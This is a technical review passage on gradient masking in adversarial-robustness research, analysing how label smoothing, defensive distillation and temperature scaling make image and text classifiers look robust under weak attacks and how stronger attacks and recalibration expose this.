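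A transferred attack that fails is much weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because transfer works only if the two networks share adversarial examples. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks aimed at the least likely class, with no random start. It scored 97.9% under FGSM, higher than its clean accuracy of 92.6%, but 0.0% under seven steps of PGD. It kept 80.9% accuracy against FGSM perturbations computed on an undefended network, so an evaluator who ran only this transfer test would have thought it quite robust.

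Shafahi and colleagues saw something similar on MNIST. Training with Gaussian noise alone protected networks against attacks computed on an ordinary network but did little against white-box attacks. Label smoothing or logit squeezing without noise protected against neither. The combined recipes' success against transferred attacks may therefore come largely from the noise, and it is weak evidence that these recipes eliminate adversarial examples.

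An early ImageNet study explicitly made the mistaken inference that its network would resist attackers who could not see its parameters, because many-step attacks did not transfer reliably between networks. The network had been trained on one-step attacks, and many-step attacks still fooled it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that it did not resist attackers without access to its parameters either. One-step training can produce a network whose loss curves sharply near the training images, so that a single gradient is a poor guide to the loss even a short distance away.

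### A network built to mask its gradients

Naseer and colleagues deliberately produced masking by training a ResNet-18 on one-step adversarial examples with smoothed labels. The network scored about 75% under 20 steps of PGD. With a label of 0.25 for the true class and 0.083 for each wrong class, the loss is smallest at a margin of log 3, or about 1.1. Fu and colleagues got almost the same PGD accuracy from heavy smoothing without adversarial examples, so the one-step examples may have contributed little to the score. But the architectures differ, and the match could be a coincidence.

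The masking largely disappeared with ten-step examples, so softened labels are most suspect when combined with one-step examples. That combination is attractive because it is fast, and several published defences use it or something similar.

To expose this kind of masking, Naseer and colleagues designed the guided projected gradient attack. Like PGD, it moves the pixels in small steps and stays within the budget, but it differs in how it chooses the direction:

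1. It takes guidance from a second network, the surrogate, through a loss that Naseer and colleagues call "match and deceive". An ordinary network has no plateau of the kind that smoothing produces, so it can supply a direction where the defended network's own gradient is uninformative.
2. It rescales the logits, so that their overall size does not distort the loss.

Rescaling matters for softened networks because their incorrect classes have nearly equal logits. Larger logits concentrate the attack on the class that is easiest to reach, as in Yu and colleagues' rescaled loss.

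According to Naseer and colleagues, the guided attack does not need random restarts, many steps or a search for a good step size. They also added it to AutoAttack, which made the ensemble more efficient and faster to converge. The guided attack still depends on the surrogate providing useful directions, so its failure would not prove robustness either.

They tried the attack on two defences that combine softened labels with perturbed training pictures. Feature scattering perturbs a whole batch of pictures at once to move its internal features as far as possible from those of the clean batch, then trains on the result with smoothed labels. Adversarial vertex mixup extends an ordinary adversarial perturbation beyond the budget and trains on random blends of the clean picture and this exaggerated one. It also blends the labels, smoothing them more heavily the closer the blend is to the exaggerated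 picture.

Feature scattering had plenty of hidden weakness to find, since Croce and Hein had already cut its reported accuracy by 24 points with AutoAttack.

### Bilateral adversarial training

Wang and Zhang wanted to make adversarial training both faster and more robust. They first observed that adversarially trained networks have small gradients. On CIFAR-10 test images, the average squared length of the loss gradient was 395 for an undefended network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. They reasoned that if the gradient is extremely small, gradient-based attacks are likely to fail however many steps they take. But this also describes gradient masking. A small gradient at an image protects it only if the gradient stays small everywhere the attacker can reach.

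Their method perturbs the label as well as the picture. For the picture, it takes one step towards the most confusing class, the wrong class with the highest probability, from a random starting point. For the label, it looks for the change that raises the loss most. The loss gradient with respect to the label of class k is vₖ = −log pₖ, so the method moves a share ε_y of the label away from the true class and gives most of it to the classes that the network considers least likely:

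label of wrong class k = ε_y/(K − 1) · (vₖ − v_min + γ) / (v̄ − v_min + γ)

Here v_min and v̄ are the smallest and average v among the wrong classes, and γ is a small constant such as 0.01. For the cat picture with ε_y = 0.2, the new label is 0.8 for cat, 0.002 for dog and 0.198 for truck. If the network gave dog and truck equal scores, each would get 0.1, as in ordinary label smoothing. Wang and Zhang therefore describe label smoothing as an adversarial perturbation of the label.

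They also reported what each part contributed on CIFAR-10. The smoothed network in the table used ε_y = 0.5, or α of about 0.56.

| Training examples | Labels | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Hard | 89.9% | 62.6% | 43.4% |
| One-step | Uniformly smoothed | 91.1% | 70.6% | 53.3% |
| One-step | Adversarial | 90.7% | 69.6% | 55.3% |
| Many-step | Hard | 88.0% | 57.0% | 47.6% |
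| Many-step | Adversarial | 86.8% | 63.4% | 53.2% |

With hard labels, one-step training was about four points worse than many-step training. Softened labels added 10 to 12 points and put one-step training ahead. Its whole lead over standard adversarial training therefore came from the labels, mostly from plain smoothing.

Their best network was trained longer and with half the usual budget. It kept 66.9% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy. With the margin loss, it kept 60.3% under 200 steps and 59.3% under 1,000. This was a careful test by the standards of 2019, and accuracy seemed to have levelled off.

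AutoAttack later reduced the first bilateral network's robust accuracy to 26.93%, well below that of standard adversarial training, and cut that of a second bilateral network from 58.6% to 29.35%. Compared with standard adversarial training, bilateral training had made the networks more accurate on clean images but considerably less robust.

Wang and Zhang checked for gradient masking with transferred attacks. Their bilateral network had a clean accuracy of 90.7%. Its accuracy was 88.8% against 20-step PGD perturbations computed on an undefended network and 71.0% against perturbations computed on a second bilateral network. Both figures were well above its white-box accuracy, and Wang and Zhang concluded that their networks did not mask gradients.

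The test could not support that conclusion, because it showed only that two transferred attacks were weaker than PGD, and all three could have been weak. The networks in the transfer test had also trained with the full budget, so they were not the best network described above. Perturbations from a similarly trained network fooled far more pictures than perturbations from an undefended one, so an evaluator who relies on transfer should at least include a surrogate trained in the same way as the defended network.

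### Noise combined with smoothing or squeezing

Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, examined Gaussian noise combined with label smoothing or logit squeezing, which Shafahi and colleagues had proposed as a replacement for adversarial training. They argue that noise with label smoothing does not make a network more robust. They propose a measure of how strong adversarial examples are and how robust the network is, based on the idea that a robust network's loss surface has little curvature, and a test for gradient masking that builds on the usual comparison with black-box attacks.

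The performance of some falsely robust networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a restricted version of ImageNet fell by up to 32% compared with earlier evaluations. These were representative adversarially trained networks, so the drop is better evidence that gradient masking is common than that noise with smoothing causes it. The 5.0% that Mosbach and colleagues measured on an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing and noise is more direct evidence about the recipe itself.

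A plateau around a picture has almost no curvature, so a softened network could look robust if the evaluator measured curvature only close to the clean picture. The measurement is informative only if it covers the region where the plateau would end.

### Attacks that need only scores or decisions

Transfer depends on a well-chosen surrogate. Other attacks dispense with one and query the defended network directly. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use only the network's scores. Their attack is a random search that works as follows for a limit on each pixel:

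1. Change every pixel by the full budget, in vertical stripes one pixel wide whose signs are random.
2. Pick a square at a random position, and for each colour channel set the whole square to either +ε or −ε relative to the original picture.
3. Keep the change if it lowers the margin, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the picture is misclassified or the queries run out.

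If the first squares cover 10% of a CIFAR-10 image, each is 10 pixels wide and changes up to 300 of the image's 3,072 values. The attack halves the area of the squares eight times over 10,000 queries, and by the end it changes single pixels.

This search avoids two of the problems that softened outputs cause. It starts at the edge of the budget and stays there, so a plateau that ends closer to the picture cannot stop it. Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't change its path, because the same squares still lower the margin. Its weakness is in step 3, where it never accepts a square that raises the margin, even temporarily, and has few queries to search so many combinations of signs.

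Square Attack's results vary a lot between networks. On all nine MNIST defences that Croce and Hein tested, it was the strongest of the four attacks in AutoAttack or tied for strongest. On one CIFAR-10 defence, it reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack left 32.34%, a gap that reveals gradient masking. On another CIFAR-10 defence, it left 71.43% accuracy, while the full ensemble left 0.26%.

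The attack was also weak on the CIFAR-10 networks trained with both adversarial examples and smoothed labels. The margin in these networks probably falls only after the attack has raised the score of one wrong class well above those of the other wrong classes, which small random changes rarely do.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) assumes an even more restricted attacker, who sees only the predicted label. Without scores, the attacker cannot tell whether a small change to the input helped unless the label changes. RayS therefore searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. It considers only directions that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, because PGD's solutions mostly have this form.

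The search starts by raising every pixel value equally and records how far it must go before the label changes. It then reverses the direction's signs in one block of the image and queries the model for the label at the best distance found so far. If the label is still correct, it drops the new direction after that single query. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer along the new direction, and the search locates it by repeatedly halving the interval. The blocks shrink from the whole image to small pieces. The attack succeeds if the final distance is within the budget.

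Suppose the best direction so far reaches the boundary at 10/255. A new direction that gives a wrong label at 10/255 might cross the boundary at 7/255, which would be a success at the usual budget. But if the wrong label appears only between 5/255 and 9/255 along some direction, RayS drops that direction, because its quick check finds the correct label at 10/255.

RayS uses only predicted labels, not scores, so softening has no effect on it unless those labels change. Chen and Gu report that, on several recently proposed defences, robust accuracy under RayS was as much as 28 points lower than under PGD. Because RayS has so little information, a gap that large is strong evidence that PGD had failed. RayS is a greedy search that stops improving once no single reversal helps, so it can overestimate the shortest distance to an adversarial example.

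### What a certified lower bound would add

Raising the lower bound on robust accuracy above zero requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction on a given image. None of these attacks can provide one.

The main studies that test label smoothing, logit squeezing and clean logit pairing on their own measure the robustness of their deep networks with attacks and give no certificate. Goibert and Dohmatob come closest to a certificate, with a linear classifier whose robust accuracy has an exact formula.

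A certificate would add little for Fu and colleagues' smoothed network at 8/255, because its true robust accuracy lies between 0% and 0.15%. It could be more useful at smaller budgets, where a softened network may have some real robustness but attacks cannot determine how much. It would also help with networks that combine softened labels with adversarial training and keep a large share of their accuracy under AutoAttack.

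Networks trained with Gaussian noise, such as those of Shafahi and colleagues, are natural candidates for randomised smoothing, which is unrelated to label smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability p, no perturbation with Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

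For noise of 30 on the 0 to 255 scale and p = 0.999, the guarantee covers changes up to a length of about 93. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values equally reaches that length at 1.7 per value, so this protects against a budget of about 1.7/255. Covering the usual 8/255 would require a length of 443. The same noise could then change the answer in no more than about one case in 10⁴⁹, which nobody could verify by sampling. The guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so the underlying network could still be easy to fool when it classifies a single picture.

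## Tests that change only the temperature

Label smoothing can change a network's measured robustness in two ways. It moves the decision boundaries, and it changes the outputs that an attack uses to find adversarial examples. Changing the temperature of a trained network isolates the second effect, because it leaves the set of adversarial examples unchanged. Any change in measured accuracy under attack must then come from the attack working better or worse.

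Dividing the logits by a positive temperature does not change the predicted class, so an attacker with a copy of the network can rescale its logits and search for adversarial examples on the rescaled copy, and any the attacker finds will also fool the original. This argument does not cover a temperature applied during training, and several claims of robustness have come from training at one temperature and testing at another.

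### Defensive distillation: the claim

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the best-known defence of this type. It has four steps:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a high temperature T.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and keep its output probabilities as soft labels.
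3. Train a second network with the same architecture on those labels, again at temperature T.
4. Deploy the second network at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues tested it with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack uses gradients to rank the pixels, sets the most useful ones to an extreme value and repeats until the network outputs a chosen wrong class or 112 input values have changed. For each network, they attacked 100 test images, aiming each at all nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts in total.

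| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. At T = 20 it was 99.05% on MNIST, compared with 99.51% without distillation, and 81.39% on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.95%. Distillation at T = 1 had little effect on the attack, so the protection came from the higher temperature and not from training the second network on soft labels as such.

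Papernot and colleagues attributed the result to the network's lower sensitivity to its input. For fixed logits, each probability's derivative with respect to a pixel contains a factor 1/T, so a higher temperature makes the outputs less sensitive. But the deployed network runs at temperature 1, where that factor equals 1. They argued from intuition that the weights retain the lower sensitivity, and said this needed further formal analysis. Their analysis of the training objective gives a reason to doubt this, since it shows that the ideal second network would reproduce the first one exactly.

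For most images, Papernot and colleagues appear to have measured a saturated softmax, which they interpreted as a huge reduction in sensitivity. On the CIFAR-10 network distilled at T = 100, the gradient that the attack uses had an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Their software used 32-bit numbers, and 10⁻⁴⁰ is below the smallest 32-bit number that keeps full precision.

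They also reported that distillation raised the average share of pixels an attacker must change on MNIST from 1.55% to 14.08%. The attack could change at most 112 of an image's 784 pixels, or 14.29%. Since the average is so close to this limit, the attack probably reached it often, and we can't infer how many pixels a better attack would need.

The follow-up paper *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also works against FGSM, which is the result saturation would produce.

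### Defensive distillation: the refutation

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) rebuilt the defence on MNIST at T = 100, the setting that had been hardest to attack. They first measured the sum of the logits' absolute values, which averaged 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one. Dividing the logits by 100 during training should produce roughly this increase.

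Carlini and Wagner's attack slightly modifies the one used by Papernot and colleagues. It divides the logits by T before the softmax, takes the gradient of the resulting probabilities and ranks single pixels by a slightly simpler score. On the distilled network, it reached the chosen wrong class in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on a network without distillation. Carlini and Wagner note that this comparison favours the ordinary network, because they had tuned the attack to the distilled one. The attack also worked at the other temperatures they tested between 1 and 100.

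One part of Carlini and Wagner's explanation for the original attack's failure on distilled networks is doubtful. The attack has two versions, which take gradients either before or after the softmax. Papernot and colleagues used the version after the softmax, which failed because of saturation. Carlini and Wagner argue that the version before the softmax fails too, because larger logits magnify a flaw in how it ranks pixels. But this version scores each pair of pixels by multiplying two sums of logit gradients, so multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies every score by 10,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged. If it does worse on distilled networks, the cause must be something other than the scale of the logits.

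A few weeks later, Carlini and Wagner replaced the loss as well. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced three attacks, one for each common measure of distance, and reported 100% success on both distilled and undistilled networks. To choose the loss, they compared seven candidates on an ordinary MNIST network, with 1,000 attempts each. Two of them measure how far the target class is behind the leading class, one in probabilities and the other in logits. These two always have the same sign, so they agree on which inputs are adversarial. When the attack aimed at the hardest wrong class for each image, the probability version succeeded in 18% of attempts and the logit version in 100%.

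That gap comes mainly from the change in gradient size during the attack, not from rounding. Carlini and Wagner moved along straight lines from clean images to adversarial examples and found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the clean image and steep near the boundary. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss averaged about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, at the clean image and about one half at the closest adversarial example. A 32-bit number can represent one millionth accurately. Their attack minimizes the sum of a distance penalty and the loss multiplied by a constant c. A c large enough to start the search is about a million times too large at the end, so the search overshoots and finds a larger perturbation than necessary. With cross-entropy, the attack succeeded every time, but for random target classes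 its perturbations were about 25% longer than with the logit version.

FGSM and PGD discard the size of the gradient, so high confidence doesn't weaken them until rounding sets in. It weakens attacks that balance the gradient against a distance penalty much earlier. The same two attacks can therefore rank differently on confident and uncertain networks.

*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a simpler attack, the targeted gradient sign method, also gets past the defence. It moves the picture towards a chosen wrong class. This works because the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the class's probability minus its label. On a saturated network, the true class has probability 1 and label 1, and every other class has probability 0 and label 0, so the gradient for an untargeted attack is zero. A targeted attack lowers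 the loss for a different label, which puts 1 on the chosen wrong class t. The gradient is then −1 for the logit of class t and +1 for the true class's logit, which is the gradient of the logit margin between them. Saturation cannot shrink this gradient, provided that the software computes the loss directly from the logits.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Papernot and colleagues later revised defensive distillation to deal with numerical instabilities in the original method. It also notes that one can regard the defense as a form of gradient masking.

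### Overconfident text classifiers

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, ran the cleanest version of the experiment, on text classifiers. Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so text attacks replace them with near-synonyms or misspell them. The attacks typically choose which words to change by testing how much each one affects the probability the network gives to its answer.

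Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a pretrained language model with about 110 million parameters, to label film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative. They then changed only the temperature of the trained network. A temperature far below 1 made it overconfident, raising its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. A temperature far above 1 made it underconfident, lowering the average to 50.00007%. They ran four standard attacks with default settings. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, and DeepWordBug alters characters. Clean accuracy was 88.96% at every temperature. The figures are averages over several training runs.

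| Network and attacker's procedure | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Overconfident, attacker recalibrates | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| Overconfident, attacker optimises temperature | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.90% | 21.06% |
| Underconfident | 31.21% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
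| Underconfident, attacker recalibrates | 31.52% | 21.89% | 27.58% | 31.52% |
| Underconfident, attacker optimises temperature | 31.44% | 17.82% | 20.86% | 21.98% |

Overconfidence tripled the measured accuracy under TextFooler and DeepWordBug, though the network's answer to every possible review stayed the same. The effect was larger on AGNews, a four-class set of news articles, where accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.63% to 84.79%. The same happened with RoBERTa and BERT, two related language models.

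Raina and colleagues attribute this to a noisy search, because each trial change gives the attack little information when the confidence barely varies. To test this, they ranked the words in each review by influence on the output, for both the unchanged and the overconfident network. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 would mean the same order.

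Rounding probably explains most of that disorder. With two classes, the probability of the predicted class rises with the margin at any temperature, so ranking words by how far the probability falls without them should always give the same order. If a review has a margin of 3, and removing one word lowers it to 2 and removing another lowers it to 2.5, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.953, 0.881 and 0.924, and the attack can rank the words. At temperature 0.1, the margins become 30, 20 and 25. All three probabilities round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the two words tie and their order is arbitrary.

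The underconfident network runs into the same limit, but with confidences near one half. Numbers just above one half are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart in 32-bit arithmetic, so an average confidence of 50.00007% is only about a dozen steps above one half. Changes to the text that differ slightly in their effect will often round to the same confidence.

### The same effect by accident

A developer can accidentally produce an overconfident network. Raina and colleagues first noticed the problem while adapting Danskin's Descent Direction, a published form of adversarial training, to text. The method combines the gradients from several adversarial examples and scales every update to the same length. The resulting network had an average confidence of 99.97% and appeared far more robust than the unchanged one.

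The method's high confidence came from gradient normalisation, which scales every gradient to the same length. Removing it lowered average confidence to 96.98%, and adding it to ordinary training raised confidence from 97.08% to 99.96%. Gradient clipping, a more common technique that shortens only gradients above a set length, did not have this effect. A plausible reason is that ordinary updates shrink as the loss approaches zero, while normalised updates stay the same length and continue to push the logits apart.

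| Training with gradient normalisation | TextFooler | TextFooler, recalibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.22% | 18.79% | 59.10% | 21.11% |
| Danskin's Descent Direction | 56.54% | 18.36% | 66.73% | 22.89% |
| PGD on word representations | 58.02% | 17.73% | 67.02% | 25.74% |

In a convincing control experiment, Raina and colleagues trained the same kinds of network without normalisation, and recalibrating them changed their accuracy under attack by less than a percentage point. The adversarially trained networks kept a modest advantage. For example, the PGD-based method had 26.05% accuracy under DeepWordBug, compared with 20.11% without adversarial training.

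The strength of the training attack also affected the results. Using seven attack steps instead of three in Danskin's Descent Direction lowered accuracy under PWWS from 61.07% to 40.06% before recalibration, but raised it from 23.08% to 31.21% after recalibration. Naseer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in images.

### How the attacker undoes the temperature

Recalibration, the simpler of the two procedures in the tables, needs the network's logits and a set of labelled clean texts:

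1. Find the temperature at which the network gives the correct answers the highest average log-probability. Raina and colleagues did this by gradient descent, with up to 5,000 steps.
2. Divide the logits by that temperature and run the attack on the rescaled network.
3. Give the texts that the attack produced to the original network and count its errors.

Temperature optimisation changes the first step. The attacker runs a full attack at several temperatures on a validation set and keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy. Accuracy is high at very low and very high temperatures and low in between, so a standard one-dimensional search finds the minimum quickly. Raina and colleagues ran this search with DeepWordBug, limited to ten iterations, and the chosen temperature also worked for the other three attacks.

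Recalibrating the temperature uses only clean texts. Optimising it is much slower, since every trial requires a complete attack. If the network is behind an online service, optimisation also sends many similar queries, which the operator might notice.

Recalibration failed on the underconfident network, where accuracy under DeepWordBug remained at 31.52%. Raina and colleagues suggest that the correct temperature lies between 0 and 1, a narrow range that is hard to reach by gradient descent. Their calibration table supports the explanation that the search failed, because average confidence was still 50.00004% after recalibration. An evaluator can detect this failure by checking the confidence after recalibrating.

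Rescaling works because the logits still contain the digits that the softmax rounds away. If the attacker receives only probabilities already rounded to 1, no temperature can recover those digits, and the attacker needs a method that relies on labels or on another network. Transfer was less effective here than against the smoothed image classifier of Fu and colleagues. Under DeepWordBug, texts that fooled the unchanged DeBERTa left the Danskin network with 48.53% accuracy. This exposes masking, since the direct attack left 66.73%, but the same attack after recalibration left only 22.89%.

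A single temperature for all inputs is also crude. Yu and colleagues' image attack instead rescales the logits at every step.

### Does a higher training temperature bring real gains?

Raina and colleagues then claimed that training at a high temperature gives a real gain in robustness. Their method trains a single network with its logits divided by T, without the second network and soft labels of defensive distillation. It adds gradient normalisation to protect clean accuracy and deploys the network at temperature 1. They rightly evaluated these networks after recalibration, which removed most but not all of the gain on Rotten Tomatoes.

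| Training temperature | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, recalibrated | 88.56% | 32.40% | 18.79% | 21.36% | 21.11% |
| 200, attacked as deployed | 87.55% | 38.87% | 56.62% | 61.01% | 67.20% |
| 200, recalibrated | 87.55% | 35.83% | 26.83% | 31.49% | 35.18% |

Under DeepWordBug, 14 of the 46 points remain. The high temperature also helped when Raina and colleagues combined it with four kinds of adversarial training, except against the one attack whose examples were used in the training.

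The explanation Raina and colleagues give is weak. They point out that training at a high temperature pushes the logits further apart, and argue that an attacker must then change the logits by more to flip the answer. But larger logits usually respond more strongly to the same change in the input, so the decision boundary need not be any farther away. They also mention evidence that higher training temperatures help networks generalise, which is a more plausible explanation, although they did not test it.

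The results on other datasets are much less consistent. The next table shows accuracy after recalibration. For most datasets, the temperature is one that did well without lowering clean accuracy much. For AGNews, it is the highest one tested.

| Dataset | Training temperature | TextFooler, T = 1 → higher T | DeepWordBug, T = 1 → higher T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 200 | 18.79% → 26.83% | 21.11% → 35.18% |
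| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 10 | 5.43% → 9.17% | 11.63% → 13.45% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 100 | 20.71% → 22.96% | 17.92% → 21.63% |
| MRPC (paraphrase or not) | 10 | 38.83% → 43.92% | 33.50% → 35.04% |
| Twitter emotions | 20 | 6.53% → 6.42% | 8.20% → 8.45% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 20 | 29.46% → 23.50% | 39.08% → 34.58% |

On AGNews, accuracy fell under all four attacks at every temperature above 1. When Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 of the articles, a higher temperature helped again, raising accuracy under DeepWordBug from 40.54% to 46.54% at T = 10. This suggests that the gain depends on having little training data, but QNLI showed a small gain despite having about 105,000 training examples.

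The size of these gains is also uncertain, because results for the same setting varied by 4 to 6 points between training runs on Rotten Tomatoes and MRPC, and because choosing the best of several temperatures favours the method. The gain on Rotten Tomatoes is too large for these two effects to explain, but the gains elsewhere are mostly within the noise.

Raina and colleagues recalibrated the high-temperature networks but did not optimise the temperature. This probably matters little, because the two procedures agreed within about a point on their other overconfident networks. Raina and colleagues also ran each attack with its default settings and did not try a longer search, so the evidence supports at most a small real improvement on some small datasets.

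### A 2025 claim for image classifiers

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained image classifiers at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and tested them all at temperature 1. They present robustness to untargeted gradient attacks as a new discovery and do not cite Papernot and colleagues, although training at a high temperature and deploying at 1 is defensive distillation without the second network.

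They used two attacks with a budget of 8/255, 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and the Carlini–Wagner attack. These are the results for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Training temperature | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05% | 0% | 27.79% |
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

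At T = 100, PGD fooled the network on fewer than one picture in a hundred, while the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled it on more than half. At least 57 points of the 94.29% accuracy under PGD are therefore illusory. A transformer network showed a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was 97.87% under PGD and 38.26% under Carlini–Wagner.

The Carlini–Wagner figures are also too high. PGD fooled the undefended network, trained at T = 1, on every picture, but Carlini–Wagner left 19.19% of them correctly classified. Because it missed about a fifth of the adversarial examples there, its figures for the other networks are unreliable too.

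The jump from 0.56% at T = 10 to 91.09% at T = 30 looks like an effect of rounding. Suppose an ordinary network has a margin of 7 on some picture and its logits grow in proportion to the training temperature, as they nearly did in Carlini and Wagner's measurements. The margin is then 70 at T = 10, where PGD can still work, and 210 at T = 30, far beyond the rounding limit of about 104. Xuan and colleagues plotted logits before and after the PGD attack, and at high training temperatures the logits barely changed, as happens when the attack has no gradient to follow.

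Testing at temperature 1 attenuates the attack's gradients if the network was trained at a high temperature, although Xuan and colleagues say it ensures the opposite. They do not report the obvious test, which is to divide the logits by the training temperature before running PGD. They attribute the robustness to wrong classes that are all about equally far from the image, which leaves PGD without a clear direction. Such ties do hinder attacks on heavily smoothed networks. But if the logits are in the hundreds, a 1% difference between two wrong classes is several units, and the softmax at temperature 1 then gives one of them nearly all of the weight.

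They concede that their networks do not resist targeted attacks, but give no figures. They also did not run AutoAttack. They classify two of its components, the ratio loss (which ignores the scale of the logits) and FAB, as targeted attacks because both aim at one rival class at a time. The concession invalidates their main claim, because an image that a targeted attack pushes into a chosen wrong class is still misclassified. Resisting untargeted but not targeted attacks is also consistent with a saturated softmax, which stops only the untargeted attack.

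Some of their results do not depend on an attack, which makes them more believable. On CIFAR-100, training the 50-layer network at T = 30 raised clean accuracy from 74.58% to 78.27%. It also raised accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, from 46.47% to 50.17%. The pretrained transformer did not improve on either measure.

Xuan and colleagues also tried a high temperature within adversarial training, where they summed a loss on clean pictures, with the logits divided by T, and a loss on attacked pictures at temperature 1. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 42.63% at T = 1 to 49.16% at T = 70, while clean accuracy fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. Dividing the logits by 70 also shrinks the gradient of the clean loss about seventyfold, so the gain may come from putting more weight on attacked pictures. A control that directly reduced the weight of the clean loss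 would have separated this effect from that of the temperature itself. The experiment used no attack other than PGD. Ma and colleagues had found a similar PGD gain of 5.8 points from smoothed labels, which disappeared under a stronger attack.

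## Controlled comparisons of label smoothing within adversarial training

Ma and colleagues found that a smoothing parameter of α = 0.5 raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy by 5.8 points under PGD but did not help under a stronger attack. Milder smoothing might behave differently. Testing this requires training several networks that differ only in α and running AutoAttack on each. The studies that did this found gains of a few tenths of a point, which is close to the measurement noise.

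### One setting at a time on CIFAR-10

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, reviewed tens of papers on adversarial training and found that they used different basic training settings. Some of these settings had a large effect on robustness. On one network, increasing the weight decay (which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update) from 0.0001 to 0.0005 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. A difference that large can hide the effect of a new defence or be mistaken for it.

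Pang and colleagues therefore fixed a default recipe and changed one setting at a time. The default was PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, hard labels, no extra data and 110 epochs. They tested smoothing on ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-34-10. The table shows accuracy under 10-step PGD with five restarts and under AutoAttack, and the gap between the two.

| Smoothing | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Gap | WideResNet, PGD | WideResNet, AutoAttack | Gap |
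|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58% | 48.51% | 5.07 | 56.60% | 52.19% | 4.41 |
| 0.1 | 54.04% | 48.76% | 5.28 | 56.88% | 52.74% | 4.14 |
| 0.2 | 54.22% | 49.20% | 5.02 | 57.31% | 53.00% | 4.31 |
| 0.3 | 54.34% | 49.24% | 5.10 | 57.55% | 52.70% | 4.85 |
| 0.4 | 54.13% | 48.83% | 5.30 | 57.63% | 52.71% | 4.92 |

(If these values are the share taken from the true class, α is a ninth larger, for example 0.22 instead of 0.2.)

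All eight smoothed networks were more accurate under AutoAttack than the corresponding networks trained with hard labels. The largest gains were 0.73 points for ResNet-18 at 0.3 and 0.81 points for the WideResNet at 0.2. Smoothing changed clean accuracy by at most 0.21 points. Without adversarial training, by contrast, strong attacks reduced the accuracy of smoothed networks almost to zero.

### Signs of mild masking

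On the WideResNet, increasing the smoothing from 0.2 to 0.4 raised accuracy under PGD by 0.32 points but lowered it under AutoAttack by 0.29. At 0.4, the gain over hard labels was 1.03 points under PGD and 0.52 under AutoAttack, so about half of the PGD gain was illusory. At 0.1 and 0.2, the gain was at least as large under AutoAttack as under PGD. This suggests that PGD starts to overestimate robustness slightly when smoothing exceeds about 0.2.

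However, the gap alone is weak evidence. On 10,000 test images, gaps of 4.41 and 4.92 points are 441 and 492 images. If we treat these as independent counts, the difference of 51 images has a standard error of about 31. On ResNet-18, the gap shows no clear trend.

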